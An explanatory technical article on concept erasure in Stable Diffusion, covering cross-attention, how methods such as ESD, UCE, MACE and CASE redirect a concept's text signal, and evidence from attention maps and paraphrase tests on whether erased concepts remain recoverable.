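# What remains of an erased concept inside a diffusion model: activations, attention maps and redirected text signals

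## How text guides an image generator, and what erasing a concept means

Concept erasure edits a trained text-to-image model so that naming a particular thing no longer makes the model draw it. That thing, called the target concept, may be an object such as a church, a painter's style, a celebrity's face or a category such as nudity. Erasure usually changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so researchers can compare the original model with the erased one. An erased model that draws no church on request may have lost what it learned about churches, or only the link between the word and the picture. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how a word affects the image, which most of the research has studied in one openly released model, Stable Diffusion 1.4.

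### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to reduce the computation needed to generate images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps until an image remains. Doing this on pixels takes a lot of computation, so Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder. Its encoder network compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder network rebuilds the image from the latent. The diffusion model works only on latents. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image of 512 by 512 pixels corresponds to a latent of 64 by 64 positions.

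When a user types "a photo of a church", a text encoder, a denoising network called a U-Net and an image decoder together produce the picture. The text encoder, CLIP, was trained to match images with captions and stays frozen while the rest of the system trains. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one vector per token. Together these vectors form the text conditioning. Each vector absorbs information from other tokens in the prompt. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end-of-prompt marker, and the model still drew a puppy. An edit that targets only the word "church" may therefore miss part of what the prompt conveys.

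Generation begins with a latent of pure noise. Erasure experiments commonly use 50 denoising steps. At each step, the U-Net receives the current latent, the step number and the text conditioning, and predicts the noise in the latent. A sampling rule then removes a portion of that noise. The U-Net uses the same weights at every step, but the steps affect the image differently. According to the MACE paper, a portrait of a named actor starts as a vague outline that could be anybody, and the identity becomes clear later as details fill in. A church would presumably start as the rough shape of a building. After the last step, the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

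The U-Net is named for its shape. Its down blocks shrink the grid in stages, a middle block works on the smallest grid, and its up blocks enlarge the grid again. Shortcuts carry detail from the down blocks to the up blocks. Inside these blocks, convolutions mix neighbouring positions, self-attention layers let distant image positions exchange information, and cross-attention layers let image positions take in information from the prompt.

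### Cross-attention and guidance

Cross-attention is the only place where the prompt enters the U-Net. At each such layer the network computes a query for every image position, and a key and a value for every token. Write $\varphi(z_t)$ for the image features at step $t$ and $\tau(y)$ for the token vectors of prompt $y$. Three weight matrices then give

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \qquad K = W_K\,\tau(y), \qquad V = W_V\,\tau(y),$$

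and the layer's output is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key vector. The product $QK^T$ scores how well each image position matches each token, and the softmax turns one position's scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Suppose a prompt had three tokens and, at a position near the roofline, "church" scored 2 while the others scored 0. The softmax would give "church" about 79% of the weight and leave the other two tokens to share the rest. The output at that position is the average of the tokens' values under those weights.

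A token's attention map is its attention weights laid out over the image grid. The map shows where the token influences the image, and the values determine what it contributes there, so an edit can change one and leave the other nearly unchanged. Maps differ by depth in the network. *ColorEdit* (2024) compared maps for various objects, averaged over all steps, and found blurred structure in the down blocks and progressively clearer shape, contour and texture in the up blocks.

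Only $W_K$ and $W_V$ act directly on the text, which makes them an obvious place to intervene. But layers outside cross-attention also shape the image. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar images of cars generated from different prompts. Cross-attention's contribution depended on the word "car" being in the prompt, whereas self-attention contributed to the car's features with or without the word.

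Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of the prompt. At each step the U-Net predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and the sampler uses

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t,t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon(z_t,t)],$$

with a guidance scale $\alpha$ above 1; 7.5 is a typical choice. The bracket isolates what the prompt adds, and the scale multiplies it. If an edit makes the prediction for "a photo of a church" equal to the prediction without a prompt, the bracket is zero and no guidance scale will bring the church back.

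### What erasure is for, and how researchers score it

Developers want to erase concepts because a model trained on images from the web can imitate living artists, reproduce copyrighted pictures and generate explicit material. A filter on the output is easy to disable once the code and weights are public. Retraining on cleaned data takes a lot of compute and doesn't fully prevent explicit images. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered images, took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues found that it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on a benchmark of 4,703 risky prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. They instead changed the weights of the trained model, which they described as removing the concept permanently and making the weights safe to distribute.

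Erasure also differs in aim from machine unlearning, though people often confuse the two. According to *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), unlearning tries to undo the influence of particular training examples, while erasure suppresses a concept that the model may have learned from a great many images. A model with the concept "church" erased therefore need not resemble one trained without any images of churches.

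Researchers usually test whether an erased concept still appears when a prompt names it, and whether the model can still generate other concepts. For objects, Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 images per class from prompts of the form "an image of a [class name]" and counted how often a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, recognised the class. The classifier found a church in 73.8% of the original model's images and in 54.2% after erasure with their ESD-u method, while its accuracy on the nine other classes fell from 78.7% to 71.6%. The edit often removed the crosses but left the building. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, ran the same test on a different edit, UCE, which reduced church to 8.4% and left accuracy on the other classes at 80.2%.

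Variations on this scheme check for loopholes. The criteria in the MACE paper are efficacy (the named concept disappears), generality (its synonyms no longer produce it) and specificity (unrelated concepts stay intact). *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) also tests misspelled prompts and closely related concepts, such as other cat breeds after Grumpy Cat is erased. When Kumari and colleagues changed only the target's text embedding, a slight misspelling could bring the concept back. Changes to cross-attention were more robust to misspellings.

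Passing these tests is weak evidence of what has changed inside the model. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, compared seven edits on ten objects and three art styles. When prompts named the erased concept, classification accuracy was below 5% for all seven. On unrelated concepts it ranged from 52.2% for gradient ascent to 75.0% for UCE, so the edits affected the network differently despite their similar results on the erased concept. Lu and colleagues also note that an unedited model draws a coherent picture when given a meaningless string of letters. An edited model that draws a landscape when asked for a church could therefore have lost its information about churches, or could still have it but treat "church" as a meaningless word.

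### Which weights each method changes

The most useful way to group the methods is by the part of the model they change. Some train the weights further, which is called fine-tuning. Others are closed-form edits, in which a formula gives the new matrices directly, without a training loop. Several methods need an anchor concept, a substitute that the target's text signal should lead to instead, such as "cat" for "Grumpy Cat" or the empty prompt for "nudity". The table also includes RECE, an extension of UCE from *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The last three rows follow the descriptions in Lu, Kriplani and colleagues' comparison.

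| Method | Weights it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | Cross-attention layers only | Fine-tuning away from the target |
| ESD-u | U-Net layers other than cross-attention | Fine-tuning away from the target |
| Ablating Concepts | Cross-attention keys and values, the text embedding, or the whole U-Net, depending on the variant | Fine-tuning toward an anchor |
| UCE | Key and value matrices of cross-attention | One closed-form edit |
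| MACE | Key and value matrices of cross-attention | Closed-form edits plus a small trained add-on (LoRA) per concept |
| RECE | Key and value matrices of cross-attention | Repeated closed-form edits against text vectors that still evoke the target |
| STEREO | Layers not specified | Search for adversarial prompts, then fine-tuning |
| Gradient ascent | Layers not specified | Training loss with its sign reversed |
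| Task vectors | U-Net weights | Fine-tuning toward the target, then a shift of the weights in the opposite direction |

One sentence in the UCE paper describes ESD-u the wrong way round, as if it trained cross-attention. The table uses ESD's own definition, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) repeats.

Studies that use the same erasure method may train it with different settings. Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD for 1,000 steps. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues used 200 steps at twice the original learning rate, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) used 200 steps at ten times the original rate. Two studies of ESD may therefore involve edits of rather different strength, which could explain some of the disagreement between published results.

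UCE and ESD-x leave the weights of every convolution and self-attention layer in the U-Net unchanged, so we know without any experiment that whatever those layers held about the look of churches is still there. ESD-u leaves the cross-attention matrices unchanged and modifies the layers around them, so the same reasoning doesn't show that those layers kept what they held.

### What "the concept is still there" can mean

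Lu, Kriplani and colleagues propose two ways an edit might erase a concept. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit redirects the signal from the prompt and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the concept unlikely whatever the prompt. The distinction is helpful, but "knowledge" covers several things that experiments can test separately. Someone who finds that the concept of a church is "still there" after erasure might mean that the concept is decodable, that the model is responsive, or that the model has retained the concept.

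A concept is decodable when a classifier can detect it in the model's activations, the vectors that its layers compute while generating an image. Suppose a researcher runs a UCE-edited model on many prompts, half of which ask for a church, records the activations of one layer, and trains a linear probe (a simple classifier) to sort the two halves. If the probe succeeds, the activations differ between the two kinds of prompt, but later layers may not use that difference. The difference may also come only from the text of the prompt. UCE leaves the text encoder unchanged, so the vectors for "church" still reach the U-Net intact, and some trace of them may survive the edited matrices even if the model holds no picture of a church.

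An erased model is responsive if it draws the concept when given a matching internal signal. One could insert the keys and values that the original model computes for "church" into the erased model's cross-attention. If the erased model then draws a church, its remaining layers can still turn that signal into the right shapes. Gong and colleagues ran a similar test for nudity. They calculated a text vector that produces, in the UCE-edited model, roughly the keys and values that the word had produced in the original, and the nude images returned. Such a test is more informative than a probe because it shows what the layers do with the signal. However, the signal itself can supply part of the answer. A text vector optimised against a hundred photographs of churches may encode a lot about what churches look like.

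The strongest claim is that a concept is retained, meaning that the erased model's own weights still hold information about it. An experiment could show this for churches by giving the erased model a cue too sparse to specify a church and checking whether the model adds the steeple and arched windows by itself. The same cue would also have to fail to produce these features in a comparable network that had never learned churches, because otherwise general skill at drawing buildings could explain the result. When an edit changes only cross-attention, the unchanged layers already make retention likely, though the rewritten matrices may have held some of the original model's information about churches.

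The published evidence covers these three claims unevenly. Comparisons of attention maps and activations mostly concern what is decodable. Responsiveness has the most direct tests, because anyone can see when an erased church reappears in the output. Many researchers treat such a reappearance as proof of retention, but the strength of that inference depends on how well they checked what the test itself contributed.

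## How erasure redirects a concept's text signal to an anchor concept

Erasing a concept requires choosing what the model should draw when a prompt still names it. The original model's sensible responses to other prompts can serve as substitutes. ESD and Ablating Concepts, both from March 2023, train the U-Net toward a different noise prediction. UCE, from August 2023, uses a formula to rewrite the key and value matrices. The choice of substitute affects how much of the target's old signal an erased model can still receive.

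### Training toward a different prediction

Gandikota and colleagues derived ESD from a statement about probabilities. They wanted images that are likely under the original model, with a penalty for images that look like the target concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the weights in training, and $\eta$ for the strength of the penalty. Bayes' rule rewrites the denominator in terms of how likely the image is with and without the prompt. Since a diffusion model's noise prediction corresponds to the gradient of a log-probability, the formula becomes a training target for the edited model's prediction. With $\epsilon^*_{c}$ and $\epsilon^*_{\varnothing}$ for the original model's predictions with and without the prompt, that target is

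$$\epsilon^*_{\varnothing} - \eta\,(\epsilon^*_{c} - \epsilon^*_{\varnothing}).$$

The bracketed term comes from classifier-free guidance, which adds a multiple of it, whereas ESD subtracts one. In each training step, the copy being trained partly denoises an image under the prompt "church", so the procedure needs no photographs of churches. The frozen original model then predicts the noise in that image with and without the prompt, and training moves the copy's prediction toward the target above. *FlowErase-RL* gives the loss as the squared difference between the copy's prediction and the target.

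Suppose that, for one number in the latent, the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.3 for "church". With $\eta = 1$, ESD's target for "church" is 0.2 − (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.1. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95. If its prediction without a prompt stayed at 0.2, a perfectly trained ESD model would give 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.55, the same as the original model at a guidance scale of −7.5.

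ESD therefore has no anchor concept in the strict sense. With $\eta = 0$ the edited model would treat "church" exactly like the empty prompt, and a positive $\eta$ pushes it further away from the original concept. The objective does not specify what should replace the church. *All but One* (2023), which proposes a more conservative erasure method, criticises ESD for mapping targets to unrelated concepts and for disturbing the layout of images unrelated to the target.

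Kumari and colleagues avoid this by asking the user for an anchor, which should be similar to the target or a broader category that includes it. Their goal is to make the edited model's distribution of images for "Grumpy Cat" match the original model's distribution for "cat". They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It reduces to a comparison of noise predictions at each step. Writing $a$ for the anchor prompt and $c$ for the target prompt, the loss is

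$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w_t\,\lVert \mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,a,t)] - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert\,\big],$$

where $w_t$ weights the steps and $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training holds the anchor's prediction fixed and moves only the target's. Strictly, the anchor's prediction should come from a frozen copy of the original model. Kumari and colleagues use the model in training instead, which saves memory, and assume that its response to "cat" barely changes. An extra loss on ordinary cat images helps to make this true, since the words "Grumpy Cat" contain "cat".

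For the training data, ChatGPT wrote 200 prompts about cats, 1,000 images were generated from them, and "cat" was then replaced with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. A simpler variant pairs "photo of Grumpy Cat" with a random cat picture and trains the model in the usual way. The version that matches predictions learned faster and did less damage to related concepts.

This fine-tuning objective is a more literal redirection than the other. At zero loss, the model would predict the same noise for both prompts. But the noisy training images show ordinary cats, so the loss never directly constrains the model's predictions on a partly denoised image of Grumpy Cat. ESD instead trains on partly denoised images generated from the target's own prompt, at least until the edit takes effect.

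### UCE's closed-form solution

UCE applies the same idea one stage earlier, to the keys and values. Gandikota and colleagues look for a new matrix $W$ that sends each target vector $c_i$ to the output that the old matrix gave its anchor $a_i$, while each vector $p_j$ on a list of preserved concepts keeps its old output:

$$\min_W \sum_i \lVert Wc_i - W_{\text{old}}\,a_i\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert Wp_j - W_{\text{old}}\,p_j\rVert^2$$

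They redirect an artist's name to "art", for example. If a name has several tokens, they align its last token with the last token of the anchor. This is a least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution, which takes less than a minute to compute:

$$W = \Big(\sum_i W_{\text{old}}\,a_i c_i^T + \sum_j W_{\text{old}}\,p_j p_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_i c_i^T + \sum_j p_j p_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse doesn't exist when the two lists contain only a few vectors. *Empty Space* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) restates UCE with an additional penalty, $\lambda\lVert W - W_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$, which adds $\lambda$ times the identity matrix inside both brackets and guarantees a unique solution. It also factors out $W_{\text{old}}$ on the left, so the solution is $W = W_{\text{old}}M$.

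The matrix $M$ depends only on the text vectors, so the same matrix applies to the keys and values in every cross-attention layer. A UCE-edited model given the text conditioning $\tau$ therefore computes exactly what the original model would compute from the altered conditioning $M\tau$.

### A worked example in two dimensions

This illustrative example uses text vectors with two entries. Real ones in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768, but two are enough to show what UCE can and can't make inaccessible. Let the old projection be the identity matrix, so each text vector is its own value vector. Let the target be $c = (1, 0)$ and the anchor be $a = (0.6, 0.8)$.

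If the developer redirects only $c$ and otherwise changes the matrix as little as possible, the result is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$W$ sends $c$ to $a$, as intended. It is also invertible, with a determinant of 0.6, so some input still produces the old value, $(1, 0)$. That input is about $(1.67, -1.33)$. Perhaps no ordinary prompt produces this vector, but anyone who can feed vectors straight into the U-Net can supply it. The same argument holds in 768 dimensions for a single redirection, as long as the target and the anchor are not at right angles.

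This edit also moves any other input $x$ by $(c\cdot x)(a-c)$, in proportion to the input's overlap with the target. Even the anchor moves, from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0.36, 1.28)$. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly reports that after an edit removed the style "Abstractionism", the model kept other styles less well the closer their text vectors were to that of the erased style.

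Suppose the developer now requires the anchor to keep its old value as well. The matrix becomes

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.8 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second column is half the first, so the matrix is singular and every output is a multiple of $a$. No input can now produce the old value $(1, 0)$. The nearest reachable output is $(0.36, 0.48)$, which is 0.8 away.

That distance depends on how much the target resembles the concepts on the preservation list. It falls to 0.28 when the anchor moves much closer to the target, at $(0.96, 0.28)$. With more preserved concepts, it is the distance from the target's old value to the nearest combination of their values. A developer who erases Grumpy Cat and protects a dozen other cats may therefore leave most of Grumpy Cat's old signal reachable through the others. If the target's vector is an exact combination of the preserved vectors, preserving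 them forces the matrix to keep the target's old value too, so it cannot also erase the target.

When the penalty has weight $\lambda = 0.01$, the second matrix is invertible again, but the input that restores the old value is about 37 units long, compared with 1 for the target. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the setting that *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* uses for UCE, an input of length 1.7 is enough. This setting also weakens the redirection in the first example, moving $c$ only two-thirds of the way to $a$. The redirection is more complete for longer target vectors, and one of length 10 would move 99.5% of the way.

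Which of the two matrices better describes a real edit depends on the preservation list. Gandikota and colleagues used no list when they erased objects, so their church edit resembles the invertible case. For artists, they erased some of 1,000 names and preserved the rest. On ordinary captions, the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its text, was 31.32 for the original model, 30.08 after they erased 100 artists and 21.06 after they erased 500. A matrix acting on 768 entries cannot, in general, satisfy 1,000 separate requirements, so the formula gives a compromise, which gets worse as more of the required outputs differ from the original ones.

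This kind of edit also leaves a trace in the weights. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the difference between the original and edited weights can by itself reveal which concept a developer erased.

### Which layers are intact by construction

UCE changes only the weights that compute cross-attention keys and values, so the rest of the model can still generate the erased concept. Substituting the original model's keys and values for "church" in every cross-attention layer makes the edited model produce exactly the same image as the original from the same starting noise. This follows from UCE's design, so running the experiment would only test the code. The same holds for MACE and for the version of Ablating Concepts that tunes only keys and values. It may not hold for ESD-x, because Gandikota and colleagues define it as tuning the cross-attention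 parameters in general, which may include the queries. There one would have to restore the whole output of each cross-attention layer.

"Intact" here refers to the weights. The activations in those layers change because the layers receive a different signal, so comparing activations will show differences throughout the network, even where the weights are unchanged.

In ESD-u, by contrast, the text signal for "church" is not redirected. The edited layers may have lost the ability to draw a church, or they may have changed just enough to respond differently to the same signal.

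Gandikota and colleagues found that erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also removed features of that style from images in the style of other artists. ESD-x removed the style mainly when the prompt named Van Gogh. ESD-u therefore changes how the U-Net generates images, beyond its response to one name. Only a direct test could show whether the edited layers can still produce the style from a suitable signal.

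### Traces in neighbouring tokens

Redirection works on the vectors that the developer chose to redirect. The text encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so in "a photo of a church at night" the vectors for "at" and "night" also contain some information about the church, as do the end-of-prompt and padding vectors. UCE's formula moves these vectors only to the extent that they resemble the vector of the target's name.

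Lu and colleagues designed the first stage of MACE around this problem, after finding that a prompt could still produce a puppy without the vector for "puppy". They solve a least-squares problem much like UCE's, but for the words that accompany the target:

$$\min_{W'} \sum_i \lVert W' e_i^{f} - W e_i^{g}\rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_j \lVert W' e_j^{p} - W e_j^{p}\rVert^2$$

Suppose the target is "airplane" and the anchor is "sky". Here $e_i^f$ is the vector of a word that appears beside "airplane" in a prompt, and $e_i^g$ is the vector of the same word when "sky" replaces "airplane". The vectors $e_j^p$ represent material to preserve, by default from a large set of image captions. After the edit, the words around "airplane" produce the keys and values that they would have produced around "sky".

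This stage deliberately leaves the keys and values of "airplane" itself unchanged. In a second stage, Lu and colleagues generate eight images of the target, mark the object in each with a segmentation model, and train a small add-on that lowers attention to the target's tokens in that region. MACE therefore redirects the signal from the surrounding words but suppresses attention to the target's name, which is one reason the attention maps of erased models differ between methods.

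### Paraphrases

A prompt can also evoke a concept in words that the developer never listed. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, presented at ICML 2026, argues that paraphrases which avoid the target's name consistently bypass closed-form edits. The paper attributes this to the edits representing the concept by the text encoder's response to a few short prompts containing the name. It proposes PURE, a method that uses cross-attention activations instead. A later version, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026), renames the method CASE and describes the experiments in detail.

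Moon and colleagues first compared a concept's text vectors with the activations its prompts cause during denoising. They took six short prompts for the concept, such as "a photo of" followed by a character's name, and extracted the main directions of variation from the text vectors and, separately, from the activations. They then trained a simple classifier on each representation to separate the concept from others in its category. On varied, unseen natural prompts, the activation classifier recognised the concept about five times as often as the text classifier. So the original model's activations have more in common across wordings than the text vectors do, and an edit built from six text vectors will miss many wordings.

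Their main experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ten concepts, with 10,000 differently worded prompts describing each concept. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found the target concept. CURE, a closed-form method from 2025, projects the target's text directions out of the key and value matrices and does not use an anchor concept.

| Model | Art styles | Characters | Celebrities | Nudity |
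|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5 | 85.5 | 68.5 | 37.7 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 1.4 | 7.8 | 15.2 |
| MACE | 18.9 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| UCE | 37.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 19.6 |
| CURE | 42.7 | 46.3 | 48.2 | 26.3 |
| CASE | 20.7 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 1.6 |

The claim that closed-form edits leak holds for CURE in every category. For UCE, it holds for art styles and nudity but not for characters and celebrities, where UCE nearly eliminated the target and did better than CASE. A plausible reason is that a name like "Pikachu" has few substitutes, while a prompt can evoke a painter's style through subjects, colours and periods as well as the name. Some of the reworded prompts still include the name, so these rates don't isolate the nameless paraphrases described in the ICML abstract. Erasing styles with UCE also weakened other artists' styles, which the detector recognised in only 14.0% of images, compared with 63.6%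 for the original model.

Moon and colleagues also tested the conflict between redirecting and preserving by varying the number of preserved prompts from 0 to 180 while erasing Pikachu. As the number grew, the edit built from text vectors quickly lost its effect and Pikachu returned, whereas the edit built from activations weakened more slowly. Their text-based edit is a projection, not UCE, but the result is what one would expect from the two-dimensional example when preserved concepts lie close to the target.

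UCE multiplies the old matrix on the text side, so a suitable text vector can undo a single redirection. CASE instead multiplies it on the output side, which removes certain directions from every key and value, whatever the input. If a removed direction is at right angles to everything the developer chose to preserve, no text vector can restore it in that layer's keys and values. CASE does not change the convolutions or self-attention layers.

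When Novello and Tonello used UCE to erase Van Gogh's style from SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a CLIP-based classifier still assigned 86% of the images to Van Gogh, down from 100%. They attribute this to the size of the key and value matrices, which together grow from 19 million to 340 million parameters, and argue that UCE spreads many tiny changes across them. There is some reason to doubt this, since $M$ acts on the text vectors and does not depend on the size of $W_{\text{old}}$. SDXL also feeds a summary vector of the prompt into the U-Net outside cross-attention, where UCE makes no change, which may explain part of the leakage.

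### Context words

A prompt can produce the target concept without describing it. For example, "a jockey at the racetrack" will usually produce a horse. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) built such prompts from words that often accompany the target in image captions, but never its name. They erased dog, bear, horse, cat and castle from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with thirteen methods and generated around 200 images per target for each type of prompt. A CLIP classifier then assigned each image one of 65 concepts.

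The table shows averages over the five targets for some of the methods. The last column gives the model's success with related concepts, such as donkeys after erasing horses, relative to the original model. AdvUnlearn, like STEREO, adds adversarial training to fine-tuning. SEOT alters the text embeddings during generation without changing the weights.

| Model | Target absent when named (%) | Target drawn from context words (%) | Related concepts preserved (%) |
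|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 58.7 | 100.0 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |

UCE reduced recovery through context words from 58.7% to 10.5%, even though none of those prompts contained the word it redirects. The two-dimensional example suggests this is because the edit moves every text vector in proportion to its overlap with the target's, and "jockey" presumably overlaps with "horse". The standard deviation across the five targets is 23.4, which with a mean of 10.5 is only possible if nearly all the recovery came from one target, in roughly half of its images. For the other four, the redirection extended almost completely to the context words.

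None of the thirteen methods removed the named target in more than 90% of images while keeping more than 80% of the original performance on related concepts. Wang and colleagues argue that no method could do both perfectly, because related concepts share activations. Xie and colleagues describe the opposite premise, that concepts are at least partly separable inside the model, as the basis of most erasure methods. To measure the overlap, Wang and colleagues estimate a coefficient $\kappa$, the share of the target's activations at one layer that lie close to those of a neighbouring concept. It ranges from 0.27 for castle to 0.89 for dog. They then prove that

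$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target, $\gamma$ is a limit on how far the edit moves the activations of other concepts on average, and $L$ is a constant that limits how quickly the image can change as activations change.

The proof assumes that robust erasure must move every activation in the target's region by some minimum distance, including those that a neighbouring concept produces. This assumption may not hold for edits to the text signal, because "a horse in a field" and "a donkey in a field" may produce similar activations at one layer and still have text vectors different enough for UCE to move one much more than the other. But Wang and colleagues also find substantial overlap in the text vectors for nine of ten concepts in SDXL, so in models with CLIP encoders the vectors may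 seldom differ enough for this.

The measurements support the direction of the effect better than its size. STEREO preserved 32.0% of performance on the neighbours of castle and 1.8% on those of dog, and the other three targets fell between them in the predicted order. However, much of this trend depends on castle, because the other four targets are animals with similar values of $\kappa$. When Wang and colleagues added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car and tested four methods on them, average preservation again fell as $\kappa$ rose, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%.

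## What cross-attention maps show before and after erasure

To study how an edit affected the word "church", a researcher can record that word's attention map in the original model and in the edited one. Papers on erasure often print the two maps side by side as evidence that an edit worked. But a printed map is usually an average of many maps, and it depends on the image as well as the word.

### How one map is made

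Each cross-attention layer contains several heads with their own query, key and value matrices, so each head produces its own map for "church" at every denoising step. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 cross-attention heads, so a 50-step run produces 6,400 maps for each token.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, introduced the usual way of combining them. The layers work on grids of different sizes, so Tang and colleagues enlarge every map to the size of the image and then add them up:

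$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{t,\,\ell,\,h} \tilde F^{(\ell,h)}_{t,k}[x,y]$$

Here $\tilde F^{(\ell,h)}_{t,k}$ is the enlarged map for token $k$ from head $h$ of layer $\ell$ at step $t$. Dividing the sum by the number of maps gives the average. The outline consists of the positions where $D_k$ reaches a fixed fraction, between 0.3 and 0.5, of its maximum.

They checked the outlines on Stable Diffusion 2.0 by marking the objects in 200 generated images by hand. The score was intersection over union, the area the outline and the object share divided by the area either covers. With a threshold of 0.4, the maps scored 64.8 out of 100 on realistic prompts and 60.8 on prompts with randomly swapped nouns. An outline covering the whole image would have scored about 20. So in an unedited model, a noun's map falls mostly on the object the noun names.

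### What averaging hides

Attention heads differ in what they respond to. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) ranked the 128 heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by how strongly each responded to words for animals. They then generated 100 pictures of animals, averaged the maps over different sets of heads, and compared the results with outlines from a segmentation model. The table gives the intersection over union on a scale from 0 to 1.

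| Threshold | All 128 heads | 30 most relevant heads | 30 least relevant heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

The gap between the most and least relevant heads is large. The advantage of using the 30 most relevant heads over averaging all 128 is less certain, because Park and colleagues chose the number 30 using the same images, and with 20 heads the scores were lower than with all 128.

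Their most useful example is the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", for which the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The map for "mouse" covered only the animal in the 30 heads most relevant to animals, only the device in the 30 most relevant to electronics, and both when averaged over all heads. An edit that removed only one sense of a word could therefore look, in the averaged map, like a general weakening of the word's attention.

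Averaging over steps loses information too. An average weight of 0.2 at some position could come from 0.2 at all 50 steps, or from 1 at ten steps and 0 at the rest. The timing affects what the model draws. In *SPARE*, Mola, Pereira and colleagues (2026) showed this by switching the prompt partway through generation. Changing "green apple" to "red apple" after five steps left the apple green, but changing "fox" to "dog" halfway through 30 steps still produced a dog. They also found that the map for "truck" became sparser as denoising went on. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) tries to keep this information by comparing tokens' maps step by step.

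The outline also doesn't show how strong the attention is, because its threshold is relative to the map's own maximum. A map that peaks at 0.5 and one that peaks at 0.005 give the same outline if they have the same shape. An erasure edit may therefore lower a word's weight everywhere without changing the outline.

### A gas pump that became a garbage truck

Mola and colleagues used cross-attention maps to argue that their erasure method, SPARE, changes what a word means to the model. Like Ablating Concepts, SPARE trains the model to move its noise predictions for the target's prompt toward those for a replacement. The training changes only a small LoRA add-on, which a developer can restrict to the weights with the most influence on the target.

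One test trained a model to replace "gas pump" with "garbage truck". The attention maps came from the U-Net's five 16×16 layers, two in the down blocks and three in the up blocks, where each position covers 32 by 32 pixels of the final image. The maps were averaged over these layers, all heads and all steps, leaving out the predictions made without a prompt. In the original model, "gas pump" attended to the region showing a gas pump. After training, it attended to the pixels of a garbage truck.

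The two models' maps already differed at the first denoising step, before any objects had emerged from the noise. Mola and colleagues infer from this that the modified cross-attention is "the primary driver of the model's behavioral change", and that SPARE has rewritten the meaning of the phrase in the weights rather than merely suppressing the old concept.

The averaged maps give this inference little support. Tang and colleagues showed that a noun's map tends to fall on whatever object the model draws for it, so we should expect the map for "gas pump" to fall on the truck in any model that draws a truck for that phrase, whichever weights the edit changed. The maps also shifted gradually toward the truck during training. In a run that replaced gas pumps with trucks, the share of images that still counted as gas pumps fell from 100% after 50 training steps to 50% after 150 and 0% after 350.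 If the map and the picture changed together, we can't tell from the map alone which one caused the other.

The difference at the first step is better evidence. If both models start from the same noise, the difference can't come from a picture that has already drifted toward a truck, so something in the network must respond differently to the phrase.

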